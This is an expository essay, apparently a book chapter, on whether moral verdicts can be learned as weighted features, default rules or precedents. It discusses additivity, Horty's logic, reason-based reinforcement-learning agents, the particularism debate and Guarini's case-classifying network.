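If one feature can stop another from mattering, a matched pair of cases proves less than people often think. In a famous example from the philosopher James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Jones means to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Smith kills and Jones only lets his cousin die, yet Jones seems just as bad. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

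Kagan objected to arguments of this kind in *The additive fallacy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan holds that they rely on the Additive Assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. If killing always adds the same amount of wrongness, a single pair of cases in which it adds nothing shows that it never adds anything. Without the assumption, the pair about the greedy cousins is not evidence about killing in other cases.

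Kagan points out that someone could describe another pair of cases that differ only in that one act is a killing and the other a letting die, but in which the killing seems far worse. If one pair were enough to prove a general claim, the two pairs would prove contradictory claims. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill compares Rachels's cases with his own, in which killing seems worse, and infers that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. That follows if each intuition is about killing in general, but if each is only about its own pair, both can be right, and the moral effect of killing depends on the other features of the case. Some philosophers go further and hold that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another.

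Kagan also asks why we should add the effects rather than multiply them. Suppose breaking a promise has a wrongness of 4, and Ben's reliance adds 3. An emergency might subtract 10, which leaves −6 without reliance and −3 with it. Or it might multiply the total by zero, which leaves 0 in both cases. If an act is wrong only when its total is above zero, both formulas permit Anna to break her promise in an emergency whether or not Ben relied on it, so we cannot tell them apart from yes/no verdicts. Ben's reliance still affects the total in an emergency only if the effects are added, and to test whether it does we would have to ask people how good or bad Anna's reasons are.

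*The Significance of Value Additivity* cites a related but older warning from G. E. Moore, who cautioned in 1903 against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a knife and fork are very useful together, but either is much less useful alone.

However, additivity can hold even when a feature changes the verdict in one matched pair and not in another. An emergency makes it permissible for Anna to break her promise, but if Ben has already released her, it changes nothing. Simple weights can explain this if the promise counts 1 against breaking it, and an emergency and a release each count 2 in favour. Either excuse is enough, so adding the second doesn't change the verdict. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, gives another example of competing features, in which someone can save a drowning person only by stealing a boat. Whether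 she should take it depends on which consideration outweighs the other, and that much is compatible with additivity.

Some patterns rule out every set of weights. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, imagines a bomb with one switch in London and one in Chicago. Both switches are up, and the bomb explodes only if they are in opposite positions. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different switch. We should panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards, but not if neither or both do.

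Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 if the corresponding villain gets through and −1 if not, and let w₁ and w₂ be their weights. The total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must be negative when both get through, so w₁ + w₂ < 0. It must also be negative when neither does, so −w₁ − w₂ < 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. Adding a constant c to the total does not help, because the two cases without an explosion then require c < 0 and the two with an explosion require c ≥ 0.

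Keeling thinks a defender of additivity can explain this example away, but presents a more general difficulty. Sometimes an act is right if at least one of two facts holds, and sometimes only if both do. When exactly one holds, the total is either w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁. These are opposites, so they can lead to the same verdict only if both are zero. If a tie makes the act right, we can represent the "at least one" cases but not the "both" cases, and if it doesn't, we can represent only the "both" cases.

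He argues that no plausible modification of the model avoids this. But a constant is enough to fit the verdicts. The promise rule needs one, which clearly stands for the promise itself, since the promise counts against Anna before anyone mentions excuses. It is less clear whether every such constant stands for a genuine reason.

### Can weights replace the Andersons' rules?

The Andersons' objection to fixed weights holds for MedEthEx's training cases if no weight may be negative, but it no longer holds if we score the situation instead of the two actions. Suppose a situation gets 8 points if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous, 3 for some harm or 6 for severe harm, and 2 for a small benefit or 4 for a large one. The doctor tries again to persuade the patient if the total is above 10. With a fully autonomous patient, the total is at most 6 + 4 = 10, so the doctor always accepts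 the refusal. With any other patient, the total exceeds 10 only if there is at least some harm or a large benefit. In all 18 cases, this gives the same answer as the rule MedEthEx learned.

Weights of 1 for preventing a collision, 2 for staying in lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 2 for preventing harm reproduce the verdicts in all six of GenEth's driving cases without any rescoring. They also avoid the contradictions in GenEth's rule, because swapping two actions reverses the sign of the total, so the weights can never rank each action above the other. For example, hitting the man in the road instead of crossing the line gets 2 − (4 × 2) = −6, so the car crosses the line.

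But a weight of 10 for staying in lane fits the six cases equally well and gives hitting the man a score of 10 − 8 = 2, so the car's preferences would be consistent but wrong.

Whether weights work also depends on which features we choose. If we replace the two villains with the single feature "the bomb will explode", one weight is enough. We could even make every combination of features a feature of its own, and then weights could reproduce any set of verdicts, but only by memorising them. The claim that moral weights add up therefore means little until we fix the list of features.

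### Predicting a verdict and making an act wrong

Replacing the villains with the explosion also gives a better explanation. A villain getting past a guard is a reason to panic only because the bomb may then explode. Keeling calls such reasons *derivative* and the reasons that explain them *ultimate*. Many features that predict moral verdicts are probably derivative.

In one of COMETH's stories, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The program's features for such cases include "Late night" and "Armed attacker". Darkness may affect people's verdicts only because the farmer can't see whether the stranger has a gun. To find out, we could add a floodlight to the story. If people then judge the farmer as they would in daytime, the darkness mattered only because it kept him from seeing whether the stranger was armed. A program that had learned to rely on "Late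 night" would predict the wrong verdict in this case, even if it had predicted every earlier one correctly.

Consent to euthanasia might matter in two ways. It may be evidence that the patient wants to die, or it may give the doctor a permission that only the patient can grant. Patients who consent usually also want to die, so ordinary cases don't show which of these matters. But a patient might write in her diary that she longs to die and never ask anyone for help, in which case she wants to die but hasn't consented. Another might consent because her relatives are tired of nursing her, although she would like to live. People who condemn a doctor for killing the first patient must think that consent is more than evidence of a wish.

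Someone might count a patient's drinking against him because they expect him to benefit less from the transplant, or because they think he deserves it less. The kidney experiments partly separate these reasons, since the descriptions in the first experiment state the years of life gained separately. The participant whose model ignored past crimes still gave drinking a large weight. If she accepted the stated figures, she was not just predicting how long each patient would live, though the experiment doesn't show whether she is right to count drinking.

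Better experiments on verdicts cannot settle that last question. In the town that tolerates broken promises to foreigners, a researcher could present two stories in which Anna breaks the same promise to Ben, identical except that Ben is a local in the first and a foreigner in the second. The townspeople would call her act wrong in the first story and permissible in the second, which would show that Ben's nationality affects their verdicts. But Ben misses his train in both stories, and someone who thinks that Anna wronged him in only one of them still has to explain why.

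## Exceptions and priorities between rules

To decide a case with weights, someone has to put a number on each feature. Most people would struggle to say how much an emergency counts, but could easily say that getting an injured neighbour to hospital matters more than giving Ben a lift. Rankings like this can settle many conflicts between rules.

Clusters of paradigm cases work best with default rules, which allow exceptions. "Breaking a promise is always wrong" is false if even one broken promise is permissible, so anyone who accepts that Anna may break her promise to take the neighbour to hospital, as in case 1001, has to give it up. We can keep "Breaking a promise is wrong" as a default rule, either by writing in an exception ("unless there is an emergency") or by leaving it unchanged and adding a higher-priority rule that one should help in an emergency.

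Exceptions and priorities give the same verdict here, but they suggest different things about what Anna still owes Ben. An exception suits the case where Ben releases Anna from her promise, because nothing of the promise remains. A priority suits the emergency better because the promise still counts, so Anna should phone Ben if she can.

The philosopher John Horty gave default rules an exact logic, which Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) use in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. It has three ingredients: a set W of facts, a set D of default rules of the form X → Y, and an ordering <, where δ₁ < δ₂ means that rule δ₂ has the higher priority. Given a set of rules that someone proposes to act on, a rule is *binding* if it meets three conditions:

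1. Its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the chosen rules.
2. Its conclusion does not contradict those facts and conclusions.
3. No rule that meets the first condition and has a higher priority leads to an incompatible conclusion.

The chosen set of rules is acceptable if it contains exactly the binding rules. Let δ₁ be "if you promised someone a lift, drive him" and δ₂ be "if someone is badly hurt, take her to hospital", with δ₂ ranked higher (δ₁ < δ₂). If Anna has promised a lift and nobody is badly hurt, only δ₁ applies. If the neighbour is badly hurt and Anna cannot do both, δ₂ defeats δ₁. If she can do both because the hospital is next to the station, both rules bind. Without a ranking, the conflict would have two acceptable sets, one for each rule, and the logic would not choose between them.

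*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes a program that learns which answers from a customer-service chatbot are unethical. It revises its rules one case at a time, keeping what it has learned and changing only what the new case requires. In the first case, the chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight without any evidence, and the trainer labels the answer unethical. The program concludes that every answer is unethical. In the second case, the chatbot makes a claim backed by evidence and the trainer accepts it, so the program narrows the rule to answers that lack evidence. After two cases about appeals to emotion, it adds a separate clause against spreading false beliefs. Dyoub and colleagues tested the program only on a small set of made-up examples and left a trial in real chats for later.

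### What a precedent settles

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, described two limits on how a later judge may change an earlier rule. The judge may only narrow the rule by adding conditions, and the narrower rule must still support the outcome of every case that earlier judges decided under the original rule.

Suppose judges have permitted 0110 and 0101 because a promiser may break her promise once the promisee has released her. A later judge cannot add "unless she gains by it", because Anna gained in 0110, or "unless he relied on her", because Ben relied on the lift in 0101. But she can add "unless she gains by it *and* he relied on her", because that changes neither outcome.

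Horty describes precedent differently in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*. He proves that two apparently distinct models of precedent are equivalent, and argues that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons more than they create and modify rules. Each decision ranks the reasons for its outcome above the reasons against it, and later decisions must not contradict that ranking. If a judge permits 0110, she ranks release above gain, and if she permits 0101, she ranks release above reliance. Condemning 0111 because Anna gained would then contradict the first decision, and condemning it because Ben relied on her would contradict the second. Only the two reasons together could justify condemning it, which is also what Raz's limits allow.

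The simplest use of precedent is to argue *a fortiori* ("all the more"). A new case must get the same verdict as a decided case if it has all the decided case's reasons for that verdict and no additional reasons against it. We can apply this to the promise table by assuming that emergency (E) and release (R) always favour permission, and that gain (S) and reliance (D) always favour wrongness. The results below are the author's own calculation.

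| Decided case | Verdict | Combinations it settles, including itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0011 | wrong | 0011 |
| 0010 | wrong | 0010, 0011 |
| 0001 | wrong | 0001, 0011 |
| 1001 | permissible | 1000, 1001, 1100, 1101 |
| 1000 | permissible | 1000, 1100 |
| 0110 | permissible | 0100, 0110, 1100, 1110 |
| 0101 | permissible | 0100, 0101, 1100, 1101 |
| 1011 | permissible | All eight with an emergency |

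The eight cases together settle 14 of the 16 combinations, three as wrong and eleven as permissible. Case 1011 contributes most. If Anna may take her neighbour to hospital even though she is paid for it and Ben was counting on her, she may certainly do so when one of those reasons against it is missing.

The two open combinations are 0000 and 0111. In 0111, Ben was counting on the lift but lets Anna off, and she takes the paid shift. The cases show that release outweighs gain and reliance separately, but not that it outweighs them together. The broad and narrow promise rules both permit 0111, although none of the eight cases settles it. In 0000, the table lists no reason on either side.

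| Method | Verdicts (of 16) | What it assumes beyond the eight verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look the case up | 8 | Nothing |
| Argue from precedent | 14 | Each feature always favours the same side |
| Apply the sparse rule | 16 | Only emergency and release matter, and either is enough to excuse Anna |

The assumption about sides rules out all but four of the 256 rules that fit the table, leaving one for each way of deciding the two open cases. The assumption is plausible here, but it can fail. For example, if Anna bullied Ben into releasing her, his "release" hardly counts in her favour.

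Judges' reasons can also settle cases that their verdicts alone leave open. A verdict of "permissible" on 1111 adds nothing without a reason, because the verdict on 1011 already settles that case. But a judge who permits 1111 *because Ben released her* ranks release above gain and reliance together, which also settles 0111.

Unlike a table of verdicts, precedents have the drawback that the order of the cases can affect the result. If the first judge had condemned 0111 on the ground that Ben relied on Anna, she would have ranked reliance above release, and a later judge would have had to condemn 0101 too. If 0101 had come first, a judge could have permitted it. Courts can correct an unlucky start only if some of them have the power to overrule earlier decisions.

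People can build a common ranking without first agreeing on a whole theory. Ilaria Canavotto, working with Horty and Eric Pacuit, wants to use this in machine ethics. Her summary in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), the report of a research seminar, proposes applying the model to a robot childminder. Suppose a father lets his tired daughter skip her nap because her grandmother is visiting, and the robot records that a visit outranks tiredness. The next week, the mother puts the girl to bed during a visit because she has a fever. The robot adds that a fever outranks a visit, and neither parent has had to write a rule about naps.

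### Agents that learn from a reprimand

Baum and colleagues apply Horty's logic to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in.

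The agent should wait if someone is on the bridge (δ₁) and rescue anyone who is drowning (δ₂). These duties conflict when the person on the bridge is blocking the way to the person in the water. An agent that has learned both rules but has not ranked them would handle the conflict as follows:

1. It finds two acceptable sets of rules, one for waiting and one for rescuing, and picks one at random. Say it picks waiting.
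2. A filter, which Baum and colleagues call a moral shield, removes every action that is incompatible with waiting. The agent can no longer step on to the bridge, though it can still move in other directions, stand still or pull out someone within reach.
3. A "moral judge" names the duty the agent neglected and the reason for it: it should have rescued the person, because the person was drowning.
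4. The agent checks whether it has a rule linking drowning to rescue, and would add one if it did not. It then ranks that rule above every rule it had just acted on, so δ₁ < δ₂.
5. The next time the same conflict arises, it goes to the rescue.

The agent can start with no moral rules and learn each one this way. The judge only has to say what the agent should have done and why, without stating a general principle, which is how people usually criticise one another.

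The verdict in this example is far from obvious. The agent has to push someone else into dangerous water to reach the drowning person, and anyone who thinks causing harm is worse than letting it happen may want the opposite ranking. Baum and colleagues find it convincing that such an agent has good reasons for what it does, but claim that its actions will be morally justified only if the judge teaches it good reasons.

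They left testing to later work. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first working version, which has a separate component for each of the two duties. One keeps the agent from pushing people off the bridge, and the other learns how to carry out a rescue. In initial simulations, the agent learned its reasons from feedback and acted on the duties it inferred. Dargasz also compared it with an agent whose reward includes a moral component, and considers the results promising, though they also revealed limitations. She also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities.

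The judge in these simulations was a program with fixed rules, so the tests show that an agent can recover rules somebody has already written down. Learning from people who disagree is much harder. If a second judge told the agent that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge, the agent would add δ₂ < δ₁ to δ₁ < δ₂. Each rule would then defeat the other, and the agent would have no duty either to wait or to rescue. Baum and colleagues recognise that people may give inconsistent feedback and leave the problem for future research. One solution, suggested by Horty's account of precedent, is to hold the second judge to the first judge's ranking unless she can point to a new reason.

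Ranking rules one by one also decides cases that the precedents leave open. If the rule about release ranks above the rules about gain and reliance, it defeats them even when both apply, so 0111 is permissible. Someone who thinks that gain and reliance are stronger reasons in combination has to add a separate rule for the combination.

### When people accept queue-jumping

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied exceptions to the rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a queue for a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In the deli scenarios, for example, a customer eating soup has dropped his spoon and wants to ask for another, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, or someone wants a sandwich.

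Participants answered yes or no to whether the person may go to the front. They also rated how much better or worse off this would make the queue-jumper, the first, middle and last people in the queue, and everyone in it combined. Finally, they rated how people would fare if everyone in that situation jumped the queue, and how likely the situation was. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, but the order made no detectable difference to the verdicts in any of the 25 scenarios.

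The researchers compared the verdicts with two simple rules. One was "never jump the queue". The other allowed queue-jumping for anyone who does not want the main service, such as a customer who needs a spoon rather than a sandwich. Neither rule fitted the verdicts, because acceptance varied by degrees from scenario to scenario. The ratings of harm to different people in the queue were closely related to one another. Verdicts were most strongly related to the rating about everyone doing the same, and the benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable effect. Verdicts at the airport also differed from those in the other two places.

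Awad and colleagues conclude that people combine quick rules with slower thinking about consequences and about what everyone could agree to. In their network model, the features of a scenario influence the ratings, which influence the verdict. Some features, such as the airport, also influence the verdict directly, and they interpret this direct influence as quick rule-following.

The varying acceptance is weaker evidence against simple rules than they suggest. If 60% of people follow one strict rule and 40% follow another, a scenario on which the rules differ will get 60% acceptance even though nobody is weighing anything. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether each person's answers fit a strict rule. The effect of the airport is also uncertain, because the reasons for jumping the queue differed from place to place, and no deli scenario involved a flight leaving in 20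 minutes.

### "Tigers have stripes"

Almost everyone would still agree that jumping a queue is wrong. Linguists call a statement like this a *generic*, which describes a kind of thing without specifying how many members of that kind fit the description. "Tigers have stripes" is true although some tigers have none. A generic can even be true when it applies to only a minority. "Snakes are venomous" sounds right, although only about 15% of snake species are.

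Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that the moral generalisations people find obvious are generics, and that people easily mistake them for universal rules. They cite experiments in which adults accepted false universal statements such as "All tigers have stripes" 78% of the time, and statements true of only one sex, such as "All lions have manes", 51% of the time. Ignorance does not explain this, because on 40% of trials in a further experiment, people accepted the second sort of statement and then correctly answered that only one sex has the feature. When they answered the question about the sexes first, they still accepted the universal statement on 19% of trials.

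The mistake happens mostly with features that seem to belong to the nature of the thing, as stripes do to tigers. Lerner and Leslie argue that wrongness seems to belong to lying in the same way. It sounds natural to explain that an act is wrong "because it is an act of lying", but odd to explain that a car has a radio because it is a car. They also cite a study in which participants judged acts such as carrying a concealed knife in either moral or practical terms. Moral judgements were more closely related than practical ones to whether people would prohibit or require the act for everyone without exception, and people made that second decision faster.

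If Lerner and Leslie are right, someone who seems sure that lying is always wrong may only be sure of the generic claim that lying is wrong, which allows exceptions. Her confidence in the universal rule would then be a poor reason to reject her verdict about a clear case that conflicts with it. One objection is that people give up "All tigers have stripes" as soon as they see a stripeless tiger, but many keep "Lying is always wrong" after hearing about a lie that saves a life. Lerner and Leslie reply that people in the experiments also kept accepting universal statements after being reminded of the exceptions.

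The extension to morality rests mainly on resemblance, since most of the experiments were about animals and everyday objects. The argument also allows us to reject a verdict for some other reason, such as that the judges profit from it. Lerner and Leslie hold that, without an independent reason to doubt our verdicts, we should always prefer the principle that fits more of them. Anyone worried about overfitting will think this gives the verdicts too much weight.

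A generic is also less useful than a default rule. The generic "Lying is wrong" allows exceptions, so no single case can refute it, and it cannot settle any single case on its own. Someone who used "Snakes are venomous" to judge each species would be wrong about most of them. A default rule adds the instruction to apply the generalisation unless something defeats it, which is good advice only where exceptions are uncommon or easy to recognise.

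### When a rule is no better than a list

Adding exceptions can always save a default rule. The table of promises fits the rule that breaking a promise is wrong except in cases 1001, 1000, 0110, 0101 and 1011. This rule returns a verdict on all 16 combinations, but it only repeats the table's verdicts and assigns "wrong" to every combination missing from the table. The precedents settle six of these missing combinations, and the rule gives the opposite verdict on all six. Under this rule, Anna may take her neighbour to hospital when Ben is counting on her, but not when he has also released her from the promise.

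An exception can excuse most cases and still make a good rule. "Unless there is an emergency or a release" excuses 12 of the 16 combinations, but its two short conditions cover all of them, including seven that nobody had judged. An exception is worth adding if it also gives the right verdict on cases other than the one that prompted it. With twenty yes/no features, an exception with one condition covers 524,288 combinations, while one that specifies all twenty features covers a single combination.

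Precedent limits this kind of patching, because a judge can treat a new case differently only by pointing to a reason that the old case lacked. She cannot, for example, condemn Anna in an emergency merely because it is Tuesday. But the limit weakens as people recognise more reasons. Case 0110, which has one reason on each side, settles 4 of 16 combinations, or a quarter. If there were ten possible reasons on each side, a case with one of each would settle 2⁹ × 2 = 1,024 of 1,048,576 combinations, or about 0.1 per cent. The result of 14 out of 16 therefore depends heavily on the small number of features. In real life, a judge who wants to avoid a precedent can usually find a new feature to cite.

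Stating what the exceptions have in common can replace a list of them. If a deli posted a notice excusing people from queuing when they have dropped a spoon, want tap water or have come to repair the oven, someone would soon arrive with a reason that is not on it. The cashier could decide that case without adding to the notice by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. This would require estimating how much the queue would slow down, and another cashier might estimate differently.

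## The objection that morality has no rules to learn

*Particularism* is the view that good moral judgement does not depend on general rules, even rules with exceptions. A particularist would tell the deli to take down its notice and rely on the cashier's judgement. *Generalism* is the opposing view that morality is best understood through principles. If particularists are right, there may be no rule behind the verdicts for a program to find in a case base.

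Hooker (1999) rejects the view in *Moral Particularism* but gives two reasons why it attracts people. The best decisions often come from sensitive people who attend closely to the details, and nobody has yet produced a plausible list of strictly ranked moral rules.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends an especially radical form of particularism. His argument has three steps:

1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may make no difference in a different one, or may even be "a reason on the other side", in Dancy's words as PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes them.
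2. If features can change sides like this, no list that gives each feature a fixed effect will return the right verdict in every case.
3. People who judge well therefore can't be relying on such a list, and moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles.

Dancy doesn't think people need shared principles to live together. A review of his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that we can mostly rely on others to do what is right, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without principles of rationality.

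The first step is called *holism* about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) stresses that holism is a claim about what is possible. It allows that some features in fact count the same way every time, but holds that any of them could count differently in another case. Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* describes a weaker view, on which some features count in favor of an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way.

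### Pleasure in cruelty and a promise won by fraud

In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine gives examples similar to Dancy's. Telling the truth is usually right, but not when the Gestapo is asking. We should usually return what we borrow, but perhaps not if the lender stole it.

These examples don't settle whether a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. Honesty might still be a reason to answer the Gestapo, but a weaker one than protecting the victim's life. To tell the difference, we need cases where no competing reason is strong enough to hide a weak one.

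Two prison guards give the same beating on the same orders. One enjoys it and the other hates it. If pleasure always counts in favour of an act, the first beating is slightly better than the second, and a strict hedonist would accept that. Most people would probably call the first beating worse, or at least no better. In their view, the guard's pleasure counts against the act, or at least doesn't count in its favour.

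However, people who say "worse" may be judging the guard rather than the beating. We could ask them which beating they would stop if they could stop only one. Someone who has no preference thinks the guard's pleasure reveals a nasty character but does not make the act worse.

The second test case is a promise obtained by a lie. Ben gets Anna to promise him a lift by telling her he has a hospital appointment, when he is really going to the races. She finds out an hour before they are due to leave. Cecchini, who defends a generalist view with several basic reasons, holds that even a promise to a would-be terrorist gives a reason to keep it, but that stronger reasons defeat that reason. The terrorist case can't show whether the promise's force is defeated or gone, because nobody should keep the promise either way. Ben's case is a better test because his day at the races harms no one. If Anna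 has nothing else to do and doesn't mind driving, a promise with any force left would oblige her to take him.

Many people would say that she may stay at home. If they are right, the fraud means that her promise is no longer a reason to drive Ben, but it doesn't make the promise a reason *against* driving him. The example therefore supports only the first half of Dancy's claim, that a reason in one case may be no reason in another.

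A generalist can also suspect that features which count for an act in one case and against it in another are only derivative reasons, in Keeling's sense, and that the more basic reasons behind them stay constant. Telling the truth may matter because people need it to run their own lives, but the Gestapo wants it in order to kill someone. It is much harder to think of a case in which an animal's suffering is in itself a reason to cause it.

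### Keeping the rule by changing it

Even if every feature can count in favour in some cases and against in others, the second step excludes only lists that give each feature a *fixed* effect. In Keeling's example of two villains, one villain's getting past the guards is a reason to panic if the other has failed, and a reason for relief if the other has succeeded. The feature's effect reverses completely, yet one short rule covers all four combinations: panic if and only if exactly one villain gets through.

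Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, generalists who also wrote the Stanford entry, make this point about holism in general. If goodness were the same thing as pleasure without malice, pleasure would count in favour of an act in some cases and not in others, but a short principle would specify which. They think Kant had a similar view of happiness, that it counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy objects that if holism is true, any principles that fit our reasons are "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is, because the principle would not fit by accident if goodness were the same thing as pleasure without malice.

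Generalists have three ways to deal with Ben's fraud, and each has a cost.

| Reply | The rule about promises | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redescribe the feature | An honestly obtained, unforced promise to do something harmless counts in favour of keeping it | The feature becomes longer and fits fewer cases |
| Put the conditions into the rule | A promise counts in favour of keeping it unless the promisee used fraud or threats, or keeping it would do serious harm | Each condition adds a clause, and the clauses may need exceptions of their own |
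| Accept a default effect | A promise counts in favour of keeping it unless something prevents this | The rule stays short but leaves out what can prevent it |

Several philosophers prefer the first reply and treat everything that bears on a reason as part of one larger "whole reason". This may be tolerable for promises, because most promises are honest and harmless. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that such large reasons may seldom recur. That would be a serious problem for anyone learning from cases, because they can't use a feature that occurs only once to judge the next case.

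The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses the second reply using the example of a rule against killing except in self-defence. The problem is that exceptions have their own exceptions. A man who could have shut the door and walked away may not be entitled to kill his attacker, unless his children were on the other side of the door.

How long the rule becomes depends on what can alter a feature's effect. For twenty yes/no features, a complete list would need this many entries:

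| What decides a feature's effect | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Only the feature itself | 20 |
| The feature, with any one other feature able to reverse it | 20 + (20 × 19) = 400 |
| The whole combination of the other nineteen features | 20 × 2¹⁹ = 10,485,760 |

Holism excludes the first row. A handbook could easily print 400 entries, most of them blank, because few features affect one another. To show that no rule is worth learning, Dancy needs something like the last row to hold, and examples of pleasure or promises changing their effect don't establish that it does.

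The third reply is closest to Dancy's own position. He accepts that some features have a default status. When pain is not bad, something must explain why, but when it is bad, no further explanation is needed. Without defaults, the colour of Anna's car would be as likely to matter as Ben's missed train. Tuck (2025) discusses the criticism that particularism lacks this kind of structure in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*.

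Richard Holton's version adds "and that's it" to a principle, as in "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong." The added words mean that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. This is shorter than listing the exceptions, but anyone who applies the principle still has to check for every one of them.

Selim Berker raises a different problem for Dancy's position. He argues that particularists must deny that there is a finite way to calculate a verdict from the reasons in a case. But then it is unclear what they mean when they call pleasure a reason that "counts in favour" of an act, since we normally understand such reasons as combining to produce a verdict. Particularists could accept a finite method of combining reasons, but Berker thinks they would then have to accept many exceptionless principles.

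### What a learner must have picked up

Nobody learns ten million entries one at a time. In 2000, the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used the fact that people learn moral terms at all as an argument against particularism:

1. People learn what "right" and "wrong" mean from a finite number of examples.
2. They then apply the words to new cases, and other people can usually follow what they are doing.
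3. They could do this only if the examples had something in common that they had picked up.
4. If right acts had nothing in common except being right, there would be no such pattern to pick up.

The promise table illustrates the third premise. A learner who gave equal weight to all 256 rules that fit the table would do no better than chance on a ninth case, so any learner who does better must favour some rules over others.

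Dancy had already replied to this kind of argument in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepts that people are supposed to learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be alike in ways that only a generalist can recognise.

On one version of this reply, people can learn a pattern without being able to state it as a rule they could use. Most of us can recognise a friend's walk from across a street but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it. In *Rules*, Paul Churchland uses computational neuroscience to suggest that moral knowledge may be a skill of this sort, which the brain stores in its trained connections instead of in sentences. John McDowell makes a related claim about words like "cruel". A beating, a practical joke and a silence can all be cruel, and on his view someone may need the concept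 of cruelty to see what they share, because a description in neutral terms might show no pattern.

Generalists reply that a skill may still follow rules. A native speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, but that doesn't mean grammar has no rules.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If they are right, some pattern must exist, and a complete table of possible cases and their correct verdicts would be a true general statement about right and wrong. Both sides deny that this table would be a principle, because it would be enormously long, full of irrelevant detail and unable to explain anything. They disagree about whether any statement is short enough to use and also explains the verdicts.

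McKeever and Ridge try to show that morality does have rules to learn. They imagine a person wise enough to judge reliably in every kind of new situation. Since her mind is finite, they argue, only a finite number of things can serve as reasons for her, and only a finite number of others can strengthen or cancel those reasons in regular ways. Critics object that nobody is this wise. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the list of rules is short, since a finite list could be as long as the list of Delphi's 11 billion parameters.

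### Guarini's network

Dancy had suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A network needs a procedure for adjusting its connections, but nobody has to give it a rule about killing. The philosopher Marcello Guarini began testing this idea in 2006. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), he describes a later network, the Moral Case Classifier, which he calls toy-like. Its middle layer, where it builds its internal representation of a case, has 24 units.

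In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include at least one of six motives or eight consequences. The network receives the case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill", "kills", "Jack", "to make money", and returns 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Training worked far better when the network had to classify the case as each phrase came in than when it had to classify it only after the last phrase. Some networks could learn only in the first way.

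Guarini was especially interested in a story by Judith Jarvis Thomson in which you wake up in hospital to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may walk away, a woman who is pregnant from rape may have an abortion. Some people agree that you may walk away but not that the woman may have an abortion, because they think of walking away as letting die and of abortion as killing.

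Guarini trained the network to agree with these people. Four training cases involved letting someone die to be free of an imposed burden, and four involved killing someone for the same reason. In the tests, the network classified all 33 new cases of the first kind as permissible and all 33 of the second as impermissible.

That is a good result, but a rule with two short clauses would give the same 66 answers: given an imposed burden, killing is impermissible and letting die is permissible. The network learned the pattern without anyone stating this rule, as Dancy had hoped, but its success isn't evidence that the pattern can't be stated as a rule.

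To find out what the network had learned, Guarini gave it incomplete cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When he replaced the act with a meaningless code and kept the freedom from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. He concludes that in this network killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour. The first test may be easier than it looks, because training on cases phrase by phrase could have given the network practice with that opening.

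He also examined the middle layer, where each case is a point in a space with 24 dimensions. In one case, Jill kills Jack to be free of an imposed burden, and avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this case as impermissible, but in the middle layer it was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. (Guarini measured closeness with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a cluster spreads in each direction.) He thinks the burden outweighs the killing in the middle layer, and the final set of connections changes the balance.

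Guarini uses this to explain how someone can hear Thomson's story and change her mind about abortion. She may feel that the two cases are alike without knowing which features make them so. If she can't point to a difference that justifies opposite verdicts, she has a reason to revise one of them, even without an exceptionless rule that covers both cases. The network can't revise its verdicts this way because it doesn't reason about them. Guarini leaves that to some further process that would use the similarities the network has learned.

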